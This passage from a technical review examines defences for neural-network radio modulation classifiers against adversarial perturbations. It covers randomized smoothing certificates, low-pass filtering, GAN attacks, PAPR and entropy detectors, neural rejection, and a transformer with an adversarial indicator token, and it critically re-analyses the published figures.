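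Using more copies at σ = 0.001 increased robustness further but made training slower. With k = 20, the training set is 21 times its original size if the original windows stay in it.

Some of the improvement may come from having more data. Kim and colleagues note that their network has more parameters than training windows, and that the noisy copies improved the classifier. Hameed and colleagues saw a similar benefit from a larger and more varied training set. Kim and colleagues also don't say whether they recomputed the perturbations for each retrained network. If they reused perturbations computed against the original network, the attack was oblivious and the results overstate the robustness.

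### What 20 votes certify

For the test-time vote, Kim and colleagues used the network trained with k = 20 and σ = 0.001. The classifier abstained on the 64-QAM window with a 14-to-6 vote. One more correct vote would have been enough for a prediction, since 15 to 5 gives p = 0.041. The other 64-QAM window, which the attacker had perturbed to look like 8PSK, received 20 correct votes. Kim and colleagues don't report how often the vote was right, wrong or inconclusive over the whole test set, so these examples only illustrate the procedure.

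At this σ, 20 unanimous votes could support a radius of 1.08σ, or about 0.0011. Converting this radius to an SPR requires the L2 norm of the window, which should be 1 according to O'Shea and West.

Measurements by Zhang and colleagues on the same dataset suggest that the norm of a signal window is much smaller than 1. Their low-pass filter removed an average of 1.94 dB from the signals and 2.47 dB from the perturbations, leaving an SPR of 15.6 dB, so the SPR before filtering was about 15.1 dB. They don't state the perturbation's norm for this measurement, but their examples elsewhere use 0.015 and 0.03, which would imply window norms of 0.085 and 0.17. The first is close to the 0.088 expected if the dataset's software divided each window by the sum of its magnitudes.

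The table shows what the values of σ mean under the two scales. A negative smoothing SNR means the added noise is stronger than the signal. All figures are calculated.

| σ | Smoothing SNR, window norm 0.085 | Smoothing SNR, window norm 1 | SPR certified by 20 unanimous votes, norm 0.085 | SPR certified by 20 unanimous votes, norm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 14.5 dB | 35.9 dB | 37.9 dB | 59.3 dB |
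| 0.005 | 0.5 dB | 21.9 dB | 23.9 dB | 45.3 dB |
| 0.01 | −5.5 dB | 15.9 dB | 17.9 dB | 39.3 dB |

The training results also fit the smaller norm better. If the windows had norm 1, noise with σ = 0.01 would be weaker than the channel noise at 10 dB SNR and should do little harm. But Kim and colleagues found that large values of σ reduced accuracy.

Even with the smaller norm, the vote is certified only against perturbations with an SPR of at least 37.9 dB. At 10 dB SNR, a perturbation received at the same power as the channel noise has an SPR of 10 dB, so its power is about 600 times the certified limit. The vote can still correct the label under such an attack, as it may have done for the second 64-QAM window, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

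### Perturbations from a generative network

Sinha and Soysal (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Wireless Signal Classifiers using CDI-aware GANs*, tested training with noise against a different attacker, one that knows the classifier and its training data but not the signal being sent, and only the statistics of its channel to the receiver. The attacker trains a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce perturbations using feedback from two discriminator networks. One discriminator pushes the received perturbation to look like Gaussian noise, and the other pushes it to resemble a gradient-based perturbation computed without a channel. The generator can then produce a new perturbation for every transmission. The attack needed about 3 dB less power than earlier attacks with the same channel knowledge to cause the same loss of accuracy.

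The classifier was again VT-CNN2, with RML2016.10a signals at 10 dB SNR. Training with noise at σ = 0.005 and either 10 or 30 copies improved accuracy at every perturbation power. Sinha and Soysal say this training effectively countered the attack up to a PNR of 0 dB (an SPR of 10 dB). No certificate at this σ could guarantee a result this good, but the attack is also weaker than a white-box attack computed for each window. A network trained on Gaussian noise may also be unusually resistant to a perturbation made to look like Gaussian noise. Sinha and Soysal don't say whether they retrained the GAN against the defended classifier.

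They object that choosing σ and k requires knowing the current channel between the attacker and the receiver, which is rarely possible. Kim and colleagues' crossover partly supports this objection, because the best σ depended on the perturbation's received power. For a certificate, however, the defender can choose σ based on how much perturbation power the certificate must cover and how much loss of clean accuracy is acceptable, without knowing any particular attacker's channel.

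Sinha and Soysal prefer adversarial training with perturbations from the defender's own GAN. This markedly improved accuracy against their attack, while training on ordinary gradient-based perturbations barely helped. The defender's GAN had a different architecture from the attacker's, but both followed the same method, so the test doesn't show how the classifier would do against an attacker who designs a new method to target it.

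### Where signals and perturbations lie in frequency

Filtered randomized smoothing, the method of Zhang and colleagues, tries to remove part of the perturbation before classification. A discrete Fourier transform splits a 128-sample window into 128 frequency bins. In RML2016.10a windows at 18 dB SNR, most of the clean signal's energy lies below bin 15, while FGSM and PGD perturbations spread over more of the band. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a low-pass filter, specifically a second-order Butterworth filter, whose power gain at frequency ω is

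$$|H(\omega)|^2=\frac{G_0^2}{1+(\omega/\omega_c)^4}$$

$G_0$ is the gain at zero frequency and $\omega_c$ is the cut-off frequency. A higher-order filter would cut off more sharply but shift the waveform more in time.

They measured the effect on each modulation with the cut-off at bin 5. The table below shows their results for seven of the 11 modulations. The SPR before filtering is calculated from the other columns.

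| Modulation | Signal loss | Perturbation loss | SPR before | SPR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | 1.75 dB | 3.83 dB | 15.32 dB | 17.40 dB |
| QPSK | 1.59 dB | 3.37 dB | 14.93 dB | 16.71 dB |
| 16-QAM | 1.62 dB | 2.52 dB | 15.28 dB | 16.18 dB |
| 64-QAM | 1.63 dB | 2.51 dB | 15.31 dB | 16.19 dB |
| PAM4 | 1.65 dB | 1.77 dB | 16.00 dB | 16.12 dB |
| GFSK | 0.29 dB | 2.13 dB | 14.57 dB | 16.41 dB |
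| AM-SSB | 9.79 dB | 2.99 dB | 15.65 dB | 8.85 dB |
| Average of all 11 | 1.94 dB | 2.47 dB | 15.08 dB | 15.61 dB |

The filter raised the average SPR by only 0.5 dB, or 1.3 dB excluding AM-SSB. It would have reduced white noise by about 10.6 dB at this cut-off, so the perturbations were much more concentrated around the signals' frequencies than white noise is, even if they spread more widely than the signals.

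For AM-SSB, the filter made the attack relatively stronger. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a symmetric filter is unsuitable for a signal with a single sideband. But the loss of 9.79 dB is nearly what white noise would lose, which fits Maroto and colleagues' report that the AM-SSB windows in this dataset contain only noise. If so, the result comes from a fault in the data and doesn't show how the filter would affect real single-sideband signals.

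### Noise before or after the filter

The receiver can add the smoothing noise before or after the filter. If the noise is added before, the filter and the network together form the base classifier. Cohen and colleagues' theorem holds for any base classifier, so the formula for the radius stays the same. The filter also removes much of the noise before the signal reaches the network.

With the defence's cut-off at bin 20, a second-order Butterworth filter passes about 35% of white noise, a reduction of 4.6 dB. A standard digital version reduces the noise by 4.9 dB. A PSK or QAM signal with 8 samples per symbol and a roll-off of 0.35 fits within about 11 bins of the centre, where the filter attenuates it by less than 0.4 dB. Certifying 20 dB SPR with 10,000 unanimous votes requires a smoothing SNR of 6 dB, which the filter would raise to roughly 10.6 dB at the network's input. Alternatively,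 the receiver could add noise with 1.7 times the amplitude and have the same noise level at the network as without the filter. If the votes stayed the same, this would improve the certified SPR by 4.6 dB.

The filter helps only if the network hasn't already learned to ignore noise outside the signal's band, as an ideal classifier would. A convolutional layer can learn to act as a low-pass filter, so a network trained on enough noisy signals may gain less than 4.6 dB from adding the filter.

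If the filter comes before the noise, the certificate applies to the filtered window, and one has to convert it back to the received one. To do so, one divides the radius by the filter's Lipschitz constant L:

$$R_{\text{received}}=\frac{R_{\text{filtered}}}{L}$$

For a linear filter, L is the largest gain at any frequency, so a Butterworth filter with $G_0=1$ leaves the radius unchanged. Setting $G_0=0.5$ would double the radius for a given vote, but it would also halve the signal's amplitude without reducing the noise, so a clear vote would be less likely.

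Filtering first does have one advantage that the radius doesn't show, because the certificate holds for any perturbation whose filtered norm is below $R_{\text{filtered}}$. At the edge of the band, a filter with its cut-off at bin 20 reduces power by about 20 dB, so the certificate covers perturbations there with about 100 times the power allowed near the centre. An attacker who stays inside the signal's band avoids this reduction.

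### Accuracy under FGSM and PGD

Zhang and colleagues found that using a filter in both training and testing gave higher accuracy than using it only at test time. They set the cut-off at bin 20 because accuracy under attack had levelled off by then. They report that the defence raised accuracy by an average of 19.37% under FGSM and 18.21% under PGD, presumably in percentage points. Adversarial training and training with noise both helped against perturbations with an L2 norm of 0.005 but lost most of their effect against stronger ones, while the filter kept working. If the windows have norm 0.085, a perturbation of 0.005 has an SPR of 24.6 dB.

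It's unclear how much the noise contributed. Zhang and colleagues say that adding it to the filtered system improved accuracy further, but they also attribute an average gain of 20% to training on filtered signals alone.

The filter's contribution is also hard to explain by the energy it removes. In the paper's measurements, a cut-off above bin 15 removes about the same share of the signal as of the perturbation, so at bin 20 the SPR hardly changes. The undefended network may be very sensitive to weak components outside the signal's band, so that removing them is enough to weaken the attack. Alternatively, the perturbations may have been computed against the original network and transferred poorly to the retrained one. If accuracy stays level up to bin 64, where the filter passes everything, the retraining explains the gain better than the filter does.

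An adaptive attack would separate these explanations. The filter is linear and differentiable, so with H for the matrix that applies it, the attacker only has to compute

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(Hx))=H^{\top}\,\nabla_u \mathcal{L}(f(u))\big|_{u=Hx}$$

The factor $H^{\top}$ removes the parts of the gradient that the filter would block, so the attacker can put that power inside the passband instead. Suppose the loss is roughly linear, the filter is ideal, and 57% of the gradient's energy lies inside the passband, as the average perturbation loss of 2.47 dB at bin 5 suggests. An attacker who ignores the filter then needs 4.9 dB more power to raise the loss as much as without the filter, but one who accounts for it needs only 2.5 dB more. The extra power needed should be smaller still at bin 20, where more of the perturbation passes.

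Zhang and colleagues don't mention computing gradients through the filter, so their gains may hold only against an attacker who doesn't account for it. An attacker who transmits over the air has a reason to keep the perturbation in the band even without this defence, because the receiver's own filters remove energy outside it.

### The certified results

The certificate covers perturbations inside and outside the signal's band, so it doesn't have this weakness. Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per window, α = 0.001 and σ = 0.001, the value that gave the best trade-off between certified accuracy and radius. They plot certified accuracy against the radius but give no values for it in the text.

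The noise level is ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues use σ as a standard deviation in their formulas but call 0.001 the noise variance. The two readings give very different guarantees, and the unknown scale of the windows adds to the uncertainty. The table assumes unanimous votes.

| Meaning of 0.001 | Window norm | Smoothing SNR | Largest radius | Certified SPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.085 | 14.5 dB | 0.0032 | 28.5 dB |
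| Standard deviation | 1 | 35.9 dB | 0.0032 | 49.9 dB |
| Variance | 0.085 | −15.5 dB | 0.10 | none possible |
| Variance | 1 | 5.9 dB | 0.10 | 19.9 dB |

In the third row, the radius would be larger than the window's own norm. An attacker could then cancel the signal completely while staying within that radius, so no useful certificate could hold. The spectral measurements suggest that the first row is right, but Zhang and colleagues define certified accuracy using example radii of 0.01 and 0.02, which are possible only if 0.001 is a variance. If the first row is right, no certificate covers even the weakest attack that Maroto and colleagues tried, at 25 dB SPR.

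The comparison with ordinary smoothing is also unclear. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their method achieves higher certified accuracy than both adversarial training and ordinary randomized smoothing. But when discussing the results, they write that ordinary smoothing "consistently outperforms other models", and that filtering after the noise beats adversarial training, without saying that it also beats ordinary smoothing. Filtering might add little or nothing to ordinary smoothing if the network had already learned to ignore noise outside the band.

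Beating adversarial training in this test is not a strong result either. The adversarial training used perturbations with norms of only 0.001 and 0.003, or SPRs of about 39 and 29 dB for a window norm of 0.085. Ordinary adversarial training also doesn't teach a network to classify signals with added Gaussian noise, which the certification vote requires.

Smoothing for audio has similar problems. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) finds that adding noise to computed features instead of the waveform can make the radius look better, but the radius then certifies something different. For example, a radio receiver that adds noise to a spectrogram certifies a limit on changes to the spectrogram, not directly on the attacker's received power. The paper recommends reporting where the noise is added, how the signal is scaled, the absolute and signal-relative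 radius, and any processing after the noise is added.

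## Detecting and rejecting perturbed signals

A detector checks a window, or a batch of windows, for signs of a perturbation, and the receiver discards suspicious signals instead of classifying them. Randomized smoothing also abstains sometimes, but only when the vote is too close. A detector can work without changes to the classifier, but it also causes the receiver to discard some clean signals.

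If s is the detector's suspicion score and the receiver rejects every window with a score above a threshold τ, an adaptive attacker solves

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\,y,\,\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon\ \text{ and }\ s(x+\delta)\le\tau$$

The 2019 tests of radio detectors used only oblivious attacks, while later work on neural rejection and transformers also attacked the detector.

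### Peak-to-average power ratio

The peak-to-average power ratio (PAPR) of a window is the power of its strongest IQ sample divided by the average power of all of them:

$$\mathrm{PAPR}=\frac{\max_t |x_t|^2}{\frac{1}{W}\sum_{t}|x_t|^2}$$

Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning*, use the peak-to-average power ratio (PAPR) because each modulation has a characteristic distribution of PAPRs. If the classifier outputs QPSK but the signal's PAPRs don't fit QPSK, the mismatch is a reason to investigate. They also expect PAPR to survive transmission better than raw amplitude, since attenuation scales peak and average power by the same factor. Echoes can still change the ratio.

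Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller used BPSK, QPSK, 8PSK and 16-QAM windows from RML2018.01a. FGSM with an ε of 0.1, or 17 dB SPR if the windows have unit power, lowered a convolutional network's accuracy from 99.9% to 48.2%. They then compared attacked and clean windows with a two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures D, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two sets of values. Its p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution, so a small p-value suggests an attack. As a control, they compared clean windows with other clean windows.

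| Modulation | 50 attacked, 50 clean | Control, 50 | 200 attacked, 200 clean | Control, 200 | Full set (two runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | 2.8×10⁻⁵ | 0.0044 | 1.5×10⁻⁹ | 0.99 | 2.5×10⁻⁴⁷, 3.7×10⁻³⁶ |
| QPSK | 4×10⁻⁴ | 0.24 | 6.1×10⁻⁵ | 0.85 | 3.7×10⁻⁴⁴, 2.0×10⁻²⁴ |
| 8PSK | 7.2×10⁻⁵ | 0.36 | 2.0×10⁻¹⁰ | 0.45 | 1.4×10⁻⁵¹, 4.4×10⁻³⁴ |
| 16-QAM | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.014 | 0.54 | 2.0×10⁻¹⁹, 3.4×10⁻¹¹ |

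With 50 windows, the test can't distinguish attacked 16-QAM from clean 16-QAM. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller explain that PAPR depends on the data in the window, and 1,024 samples hold only about 100 symbols. The points of BPSK, QPSK and 8PSK all have the same amplitude, but those of 16-QAM have three different amplitudes, so the PAPR of a 16-QAM window depends more on which symbols it contains. This variation hides the small effect of the perturbation.

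Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller expect the p-values for the controls to be close to 1, but when two sets come from the same distribution, the p-value is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A p-value as low as the 0.0044 for clean BPSK should occur about once in 230 such comparisons. A receiver with an alarm threshold of 0.01 would have raised a false alarm.

These p-values are for batches, not single windows. For two sets of n windows each, the p-value is approximately

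$$p\approx 2e^{-nD^2}$$

The results for 200 windows give a D of about 0.32 for BPSK, 0.23 for QPSK, 0.34 for 8PSK and 0.16 for 16-QAM. D is also the largest amount by which the detection rate of a detector with a single PAPR threshold can exceed its false-alarm rate. With false alarms on 5% of clean windows, such a detector would catch at most about 37% of attacked BPSK windows and 21% of attacked 16-QAM windows.

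Every window in the attacked batches was also perturbed. If the attacker perturbs only a share q of the windows, the gap shrinks to qD. With 200 windows, the test would reach a p-value of 0.001 for BPSK only if about 60% of the windows were perturbed, and it would not reach that value for 16-QAM even if all of them were.

Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller don't test an attacker who tries to preserve the PAPR, but preserving it looks easy. PAPR depends only on a window's peak and total energy, so the attacker can leave the strongest sample alone, keep the others below it, and choose a perturbation that doesn't change the energy. That still leaves most of the 2,048 input values free to change. *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2026), which also relies on one simple statistic, acknowledges the same weakness. An attacker can push the statistic close to its clean value, but the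 attack then succeeds less often or needs a larger perturbation.

### The classifier's output probabilities

The second test of Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller uses the probabilities that the network assigns to the modulations. For clean windows, a fully trained network usually gives one modulation a probability close to 1. Under FGSM, the probabilities spread over several modulations. Entropy expresses this spread as a single number:

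$$H(x)=-\sum_i p_i(x)\log p_i(x)$$

A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then compares the entropies of attacked and clean windows, with these p-values:

| Modulation | 50 attacked, 50 clean | Control, 50 | 200 attacked, 200 clean | Control, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | 1.4×10⁻²² | 0.67 | 1.0×10⁻⁸¹ | 0.70 |
| QPSK | 1.8×10⁻²² | 0.36 | 1.1×10⁻⁶⁸ | 0.53 |
| 8PSK | 4.0×10⁻¹⁵ | 0.16 | 4.2×10⁻⁶¹ | 0.45 |
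| 16-QAM | 3.6×10⁻⁶ | 0.02 | 1.0×10⁻²² | 0.61 |

On the full set, the p-values were zero to within the computer's precision, except for one of 10⁻²²⁶ for 16-QAM. The corresponding gaps for 200 windows are about 0.97, 0.89, 0.84 and 0.51, with 16-QAM again the hardest. Against this attack, entropy could therefore have been a good single-window detector for the three PSK modulations, although Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller tested it only on batches.

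The entropy test may be less reliable over the air, because a network trained on clean signals may also become uncertain when the channel distorts its input. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller don't claim that the test would still work.

A single FGSM step often leaves the window near a decision boundary, where the network is unsure. An adaptive attacker with enough power can take more steps and keep raising the probability of one wrong modulation until the network appears as confident as it does on a clean signal. Adesina and colleagues describe both tests in their review and write that most defences proposed so far, including statistical methods, become ineffective against stronger adversaries.

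*Conformal Shield* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the probabilities for conformal prediction, which outputs a set of plausible modulations rather than a single one. Each candidate modulation y′ gets a score of −log p(y′|x), and the set includes y′ unless its score is higher than about 90% of the scores of correctly labelled clean signals. A clean window should usually produce a small set containing the true modulation, so a large set is a sign of an attack. Wen and colleagues also add up the scores over all the windows cut from one longer signal, so this part of the method is a batch test too.

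Wen and colleagues tested the method on RML2016.10a windows at 16 dB SNR, using only modulations that their ResNet recognised well. The average set size grew with the perturbation's power under PGD and Carlini–Wagner, but under FGSM and at low power the attack was hard to detect from set size alone. The sums over a whole signal still shifted noticeably at 20 dB SPR. They give no detection or false-alarm rates for a fixed threshold. Their attacks target the classifier's loss and are not designed to keep the set small. An adaptive attacker would aim for a set containing a single, incorrect modulation.

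### A clash between pre-training and detection

Combining two defences can make one of them less useful. Kokalj-Filipovic, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigation of Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Classifiers Utilizing AutoEncoder Pre-training*, started a classifier from the weights of a network that had learned to reconstruct signals. This made the classifier more accurate under FGSM. They then repeated the output-probability test on classifiers for three modulations, and its p-values rose sharply for batches of 50 windows:

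| Modulation | Ordinary training | Control | With pre-training | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | about 0 | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| QPSK | about 0 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 8PSK | about 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

With pre-training, the test could not distinguish attacked 8PSK windows from clean ones, and it remained decisive only on the full dataset, because the pre-trained network's outputs for attacked windows varied less. Kokalj-Filipovic and colleagues conclude that when the classifier has this defence, the detector needs to be more sensitive or the receiver should combine the detector's result with other evidence.

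Part of the drop may be harmless. The test includes attacked windows that the network still classifies correctly, which a receiver doesn't need to reject, and pre-training produces more of them. The combination is worse only if the remaining successful attacks also become harder to detect, which the experiment doesn't measure separately. Tests of combined defences should therefore measure the detection rate on successful attacks alone.

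### Neural rejection

Neural rejection judges one window at a time. *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification* (Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, 2024; first published in a journal in 2021) adapted the method from image classification. This is not the group behind filtered randomized smoothing. The method replaces the network's final decision with a support vector machine (SVM), which classifies a new input by comparing it with selected training examples, called support vectors.

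The receiver passes the window through the network and takes the features ξ from its last layer before the output. For each modulation, a separate SVM computes a score

$$S(\xi)=\sum_i \alpha_i y_i \exp\!\big(-\gamma\|\xi-\xi_i\|^2\big)+b$$

Here the $\xi_i$ are the support vectors, $y_i$ is +1 for examples of that modulation and −1 for all others, and $\alpha_i$, b and γ are constants that training or the engineer sets. The receiver chooses the modulation with the highest score, but rejects the window if that score is below a threshold Θ. Each exponential shrinks with distance, so a feature vector far from every support vector gets a low score for every modulation.

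This works because a perturbation's effect grows as the signal passes through the network. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues compared clean windows with perturbed ones and with windows containing random noise of the same power. By the last layer, the perturbation had changed the features far more than the noise had.

They also trained the network to be less confident. Label smoothing with a parameter of 0.1 gives the true modulation a target probability of 0.909 instead of 1 and divides the rest among the other ten. They also added Gaussian noise to the training windows, with a stated variance of 0.003. If the windows had an L2 norm of 0.085, as the filtering measurements suggest, this noise would be about 100 times stronger than the signal, so 0.003 may be the standard deviation, or the windows may have been scaled differently. By a linear estimate, label smoothing and noise together raised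 the smallest L-infinity perturbation that could change the SVM's decision from 0.00113 to 0.00167, a 3.4 dB increase in power.

The attack was the fast gradient method, an L2 version of FGSM. For each wrong modulation in turn, it lowered the true modulation's score and raised the wrong one's. It was adaptive, because it counted as successful only if the window was misclassified with a highest score above Θ, but it took only one step. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues used RML2016.10a at 10 dB SNR and set Θ so that the receiver rejected 10% of the clean windows it would otherwise classify correctly. The table gives the share of attacked windows that the system either classified correctly or rejected, for the nine modulations with more than 40% clean accuracy.

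| Modulation | Undefended, 20 dB SPR | Neural rejection, 20 dB SPR | Undefended, 10 dB SPR | Neural rejection, 10 dB SPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | 64.4% | 65.5% | 0.2% | 7.0% |
| QPSK | 1.9% | 31.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| 8PSK | 1.2% | 54.4% | 0.0% | 5.9% |
| 64-QAM | 12.7% | 59.1% | 0.4% | 34.4% |
| PAM4 | 86.3% | 82.9% | 37.0% | 46.2% |
| CPFSK | 65.7% | 97.8% | 1.6% | 34.5% |
| GFSK | 74.5% | 89.5% | 1.3% | 36.3% |
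| AM-DSB | 61.0% | 85.9% | 21.0% | 61.3% |
| AM-SSB | 16.5% | 98.5% | 0.1% | 59.2% |
| Average (calculated) | 42.7% | 73.8% | 6.8% | 31.9% |

The defence helped a lot on average at 20 dB, but hardly at all for BPSK. At 10 dB, it stopped fewer than one in ten attacks on each of the three PSK modulations. Maroto and colleagues report that the AM-SSB windows contain only noise. If so, the AM-SSB result means little.

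These percentages count rejections as successes under attack, so they are not robust accuracies in the usual sense. A receiver that rejected everything would score 100% under attack. But on clean windows, Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues count rejections as errors.

### Neural rejection with adversarial training

In a follow-up, *A Hybrid Training-time and Run-time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Modulation Classification* (Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, 2024; first published by a journal in 2022), the same group combined neural rejection with adversarial training. The training sets a separate perturbation limit $\varepsilon_i$ for each window. It raises the limit gradually until PGD can fool the network within it, then holds it there, so windows near a decision boundary get only weak perturbations. Windows with a larger $\varepsilon_i$ also get more strongly smoothed labels.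 This is meant to avoid the loss of clean accuracy caused by using the same large limit for every window.

This training separated the modulations more clearly in the network's last layer. This leaves more space between them that belongs to no modulation, where neural rejection can catch attacks.

The attack was a white-box PGD attack under an L2 limit. It followed the gradient through both the SVM and the network to minimise

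$$\Psi(x')=S_y(x')-\max_{j\neq y}S_j(x')$$

and it succeeded when a wrong modulation scored higher than the true one and the rejection threshold. On 1,000 windows at 10 dB SNR and 20 dB SPR, the adversarially trained network was about 17 points more accurate than the one with label smoothing and noise. With neural rejection added to both, the advantage was about 12 points.

Clean accuracy was 74.5% for the undefended network, 75.5% for the adversarially trained one and 78.7% for the complete system. The threshold rejected 10% of clean windows. If the 78.7% covers only accepted windows, the system correctly classified 70.8% of all clean windows, slightly less than the undefended network. If rejections count as errors, as in the earlier paper, the SVM improved clean accuracy.

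Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues also attacked a rival detector, which rejects windows that an autoencoder reconstructs badly. Its inventors had computed perturbations against the classifier only. The new attack first changed the classifier's prediction, then followed the autoencoder's gradient until the reconstruction error fell below the threshold, alternating between these steps as needed. The detector's accuracy was only 10% under this attack.

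Their attack on their own defence may be weaker. With their γ of 0.01, a support vector's exponential is 0.37 at a distance of 10, but only 0.0001 at a distance of 30. If a perturbation moves the features into the empty space between modulations, all the scores become nearly constant and the gradient almost vanishes. The attack also stops once Ψ barely changes, as happens there. A stronger test would start from several random points, include a gradient-free attack, or move the features directly towards support vectors of a wrong modulation.

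Later results suggest that neural rejection does depend on the attack. *Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks* reports that neural rejection without adversarial training missed almost every window under PGD at 10 dB SPR.

### A transformer with an indicator token

That 2025 paper combines the classifier and detector in one network. A vision transformer cuts the window into short patches, turns each into a vector called a token, and combines information across the tokens through attention. It usually includes one extra token, whose final value it uses to predict the class. The new design adds a second, the adversarial indicator token, whose final value it uses to predict whether the window is clean or attacked.

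The network starts from ordinary training and then learns from pairs of clean and PGD-perturbed windows. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{modulation}}+0.9\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{detection}}$$

where the first term measures errors in naming the modulation of both windows in the pair and the second measures errors in telling them apart. Detection gets most of the weight. The indicator token adds no measurable time, and the network needs 0.21 seconds for 1,000 windows on an RTX 4080 graphics card, compared with 2.43 seconds for neural rejection.

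On RML2016.10a at 10 dB SNR, the detector caught 80% of PGD-perturbed windows at 20 dB SPR and 68% at 10 dB SPR. Its false-negative rate at 10 dB SPR was 32%, compared with almost 100% for the four other defences tested, including an ordinary adversarially trained transformer. Under the fast gradient method, it caught 85% of windows at 20 dB SPR and 89% at 10 dB SPR, where its false-negative rate was near zero. Nearly all of the remaining 11% must have been classified correctly, so a "false negative" here means a perturbed window that was neither detected nor classified correctly.

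Under BIM, the false-negative rate was between 10% and 20%, compared with more than 90% for the others. On a second dataset, with fading and sudden bursts of noise, the false-negative rate was 13% under PGD.

The indicator-token paper reports no false-positive rate. Among its reported results, false positives affect only the combined accuracy over 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked windows. This omission is serious because any detector's detection rate can be raised by accepting more false alarms, and the heavy weight on detection in the loss could increase both.

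The attacks also target the detector, so they are adaptive in design, but their description is inconsistent. The pseudocode raises the detector's loss for the label "attacked", which makes the window look clean. The text on PGD and BIM instead names the label "clean", and raising the loss for that label would make the window look more suspicious. If the code followed the text, the reported false-negative rates could be far too low.

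Even the correct version adds the two losses with equal weight. The sum can keep growing because the classifier becomes more confidently wrong, while the detector still flags the window. The alternating attack on the autoencoder avoids this by optimizing only for the condition it hasn't yet met. PGD also rescaled every perturbation to the maximum power, although a weaker one might have been harder to detect.

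### A newer detector for jamming

*CITADEL* (2026) applies a more careful test to a related problem, detecting jamming in industrial networks from measurements of the radio channel. A classifier first sorts the measurements, and a group of anomaly detectors then checks them for unfamiliar patterns. The test used PGD with 100 steps and compared it with a 10-step run to check that the attack had converged.

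One attack was designed both to make jamming look harmless and to fool a variational autoencoder, one of the anomaly detectors. At the highest power, the detectors together still caught 86.1% of the samples that the classifier got wrong. An attack on all the detectors at once would be a harder test. The result also doesn't carry over directly to modulation classifiers, because perturbations of channel measurements obey different physical limits from perturbations of IQ samples.

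### How many alarms are real

Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacked windows and raises a false alarm on 5% of clean ones, and an attacker perturbs one window in 1,000. For a million windows, the arithmetic is

| | Attacked | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Alarms | 950 | 49,950 |

Only 950 of the 50,900 alarms (1.9%) are real. A receiver that takes a million IQ samples per second and classifies every 128-sample window would raise about 390 false alarms and 7 real ones each second.

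Even catching every attack would raise the share of real alarms only to 2.0%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. The detector in SHAP-AFT flagged about 3% of clean windows, and both neural rejection systems rejected 10%. *Adversarial Example Detection and Restoration Defensive Framework for Signal Intelligent Recognition Networks* reports detecting up to 88% of perturbed signals across five attacks on RML2016.10a, but an operator can't judge that figure without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

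Counting alarms over a batch of windows helps if the attacker perturbs many windows in a row. With the same detector, 100 clean windows produce 5 alarms on average, and the chance of 20 or more is below one in a million if the errors are independent. If the attacker perturbs all 100, about 95 raise an alarm. A receiver could report an attack only when it counts at least 20 alarms in 100 windows. False alarms may come in clusters, for example when the channel changes, so the operator should choose the threshold using recordings from the receiver itself.

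### When rejection is a win for the attacker

Whether rejecting a signal stops an attack depends on the attacker's goal. Rejection stops an unlicensed transmitter from passing for a licensed one. But an attacker trying to hide a signal's modulation from an interceptor still succeeds, at least partly, because the interceptor doesn't know how to demodulate the signal.

Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues argue that even here the interceptor benefits, because it learns that someone is disguising the transmission and avoids trying to decode it with the wrong modulation. The indicator-token paper suggests that the receiver could switch to another method, such as one based on higher-order statistics. In the scenario of Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller, the defender is a jammer that tries to block BPSK signals as soon as it recognises them. If the jammer ignores rejected signals, a BPSK transmitter can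 avoid being blocked just by getting its signals rejected.

A third party can also cause rejections on purpose, for example by perturbing a licensed user's signal so that a cognitive radio discards it and fails to detect the user. Such an attacker doesn't need to evade the detector or produce a convincing wrong answer, so it may need less power than the attacks in these tests. The evaluations of neural rejection and the indicator-token transformer both count a rejected attack as a successful defence, so their results don't measure this risk.

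Rejection therefore needs its own cost. Let a wrong answer cost 1 and a rejection cost r. Suppose the detector rejects a share f of clean windows that the classifier would have got right, and catches a share d of attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. If the attacker perturbs a share q of all windows, the detector pays off when

$$q>\frac{f\,r}{f\,r+d\,(1-r)}$$

With f = 10% and d = 80%, this threshold is 1.4% of windows if a rejection is a tenth as harmful as an error, and 11% if it is half as harmful. If a rejection is as harmful as an error, the threshold is 100%, so the detector is never worth using.

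## Denoising the signal before classification

A denoiser tries to remove the perturbation so that the receiver can still classify the signal, whereas rejecting a suspicious window leaves its modulation unknown. If D is the denoiser and f the modulation classifier, the system outputs f(D(x)) for a received window x.

Denoisers rely on clean signals being a tiny fraction of all possible windows. For example, a window of 1,024 IQ samples of QPSK at 8 samples per symbol holds 128 symbols, or 256 bits. Apart from noise, those bits, the pulse shape and a few channel properties determine all 2,048 numbers in the window. Most small changes produce a window that no transmitter would send, and the denoiser should move it back to one that a transmitter could have sent.

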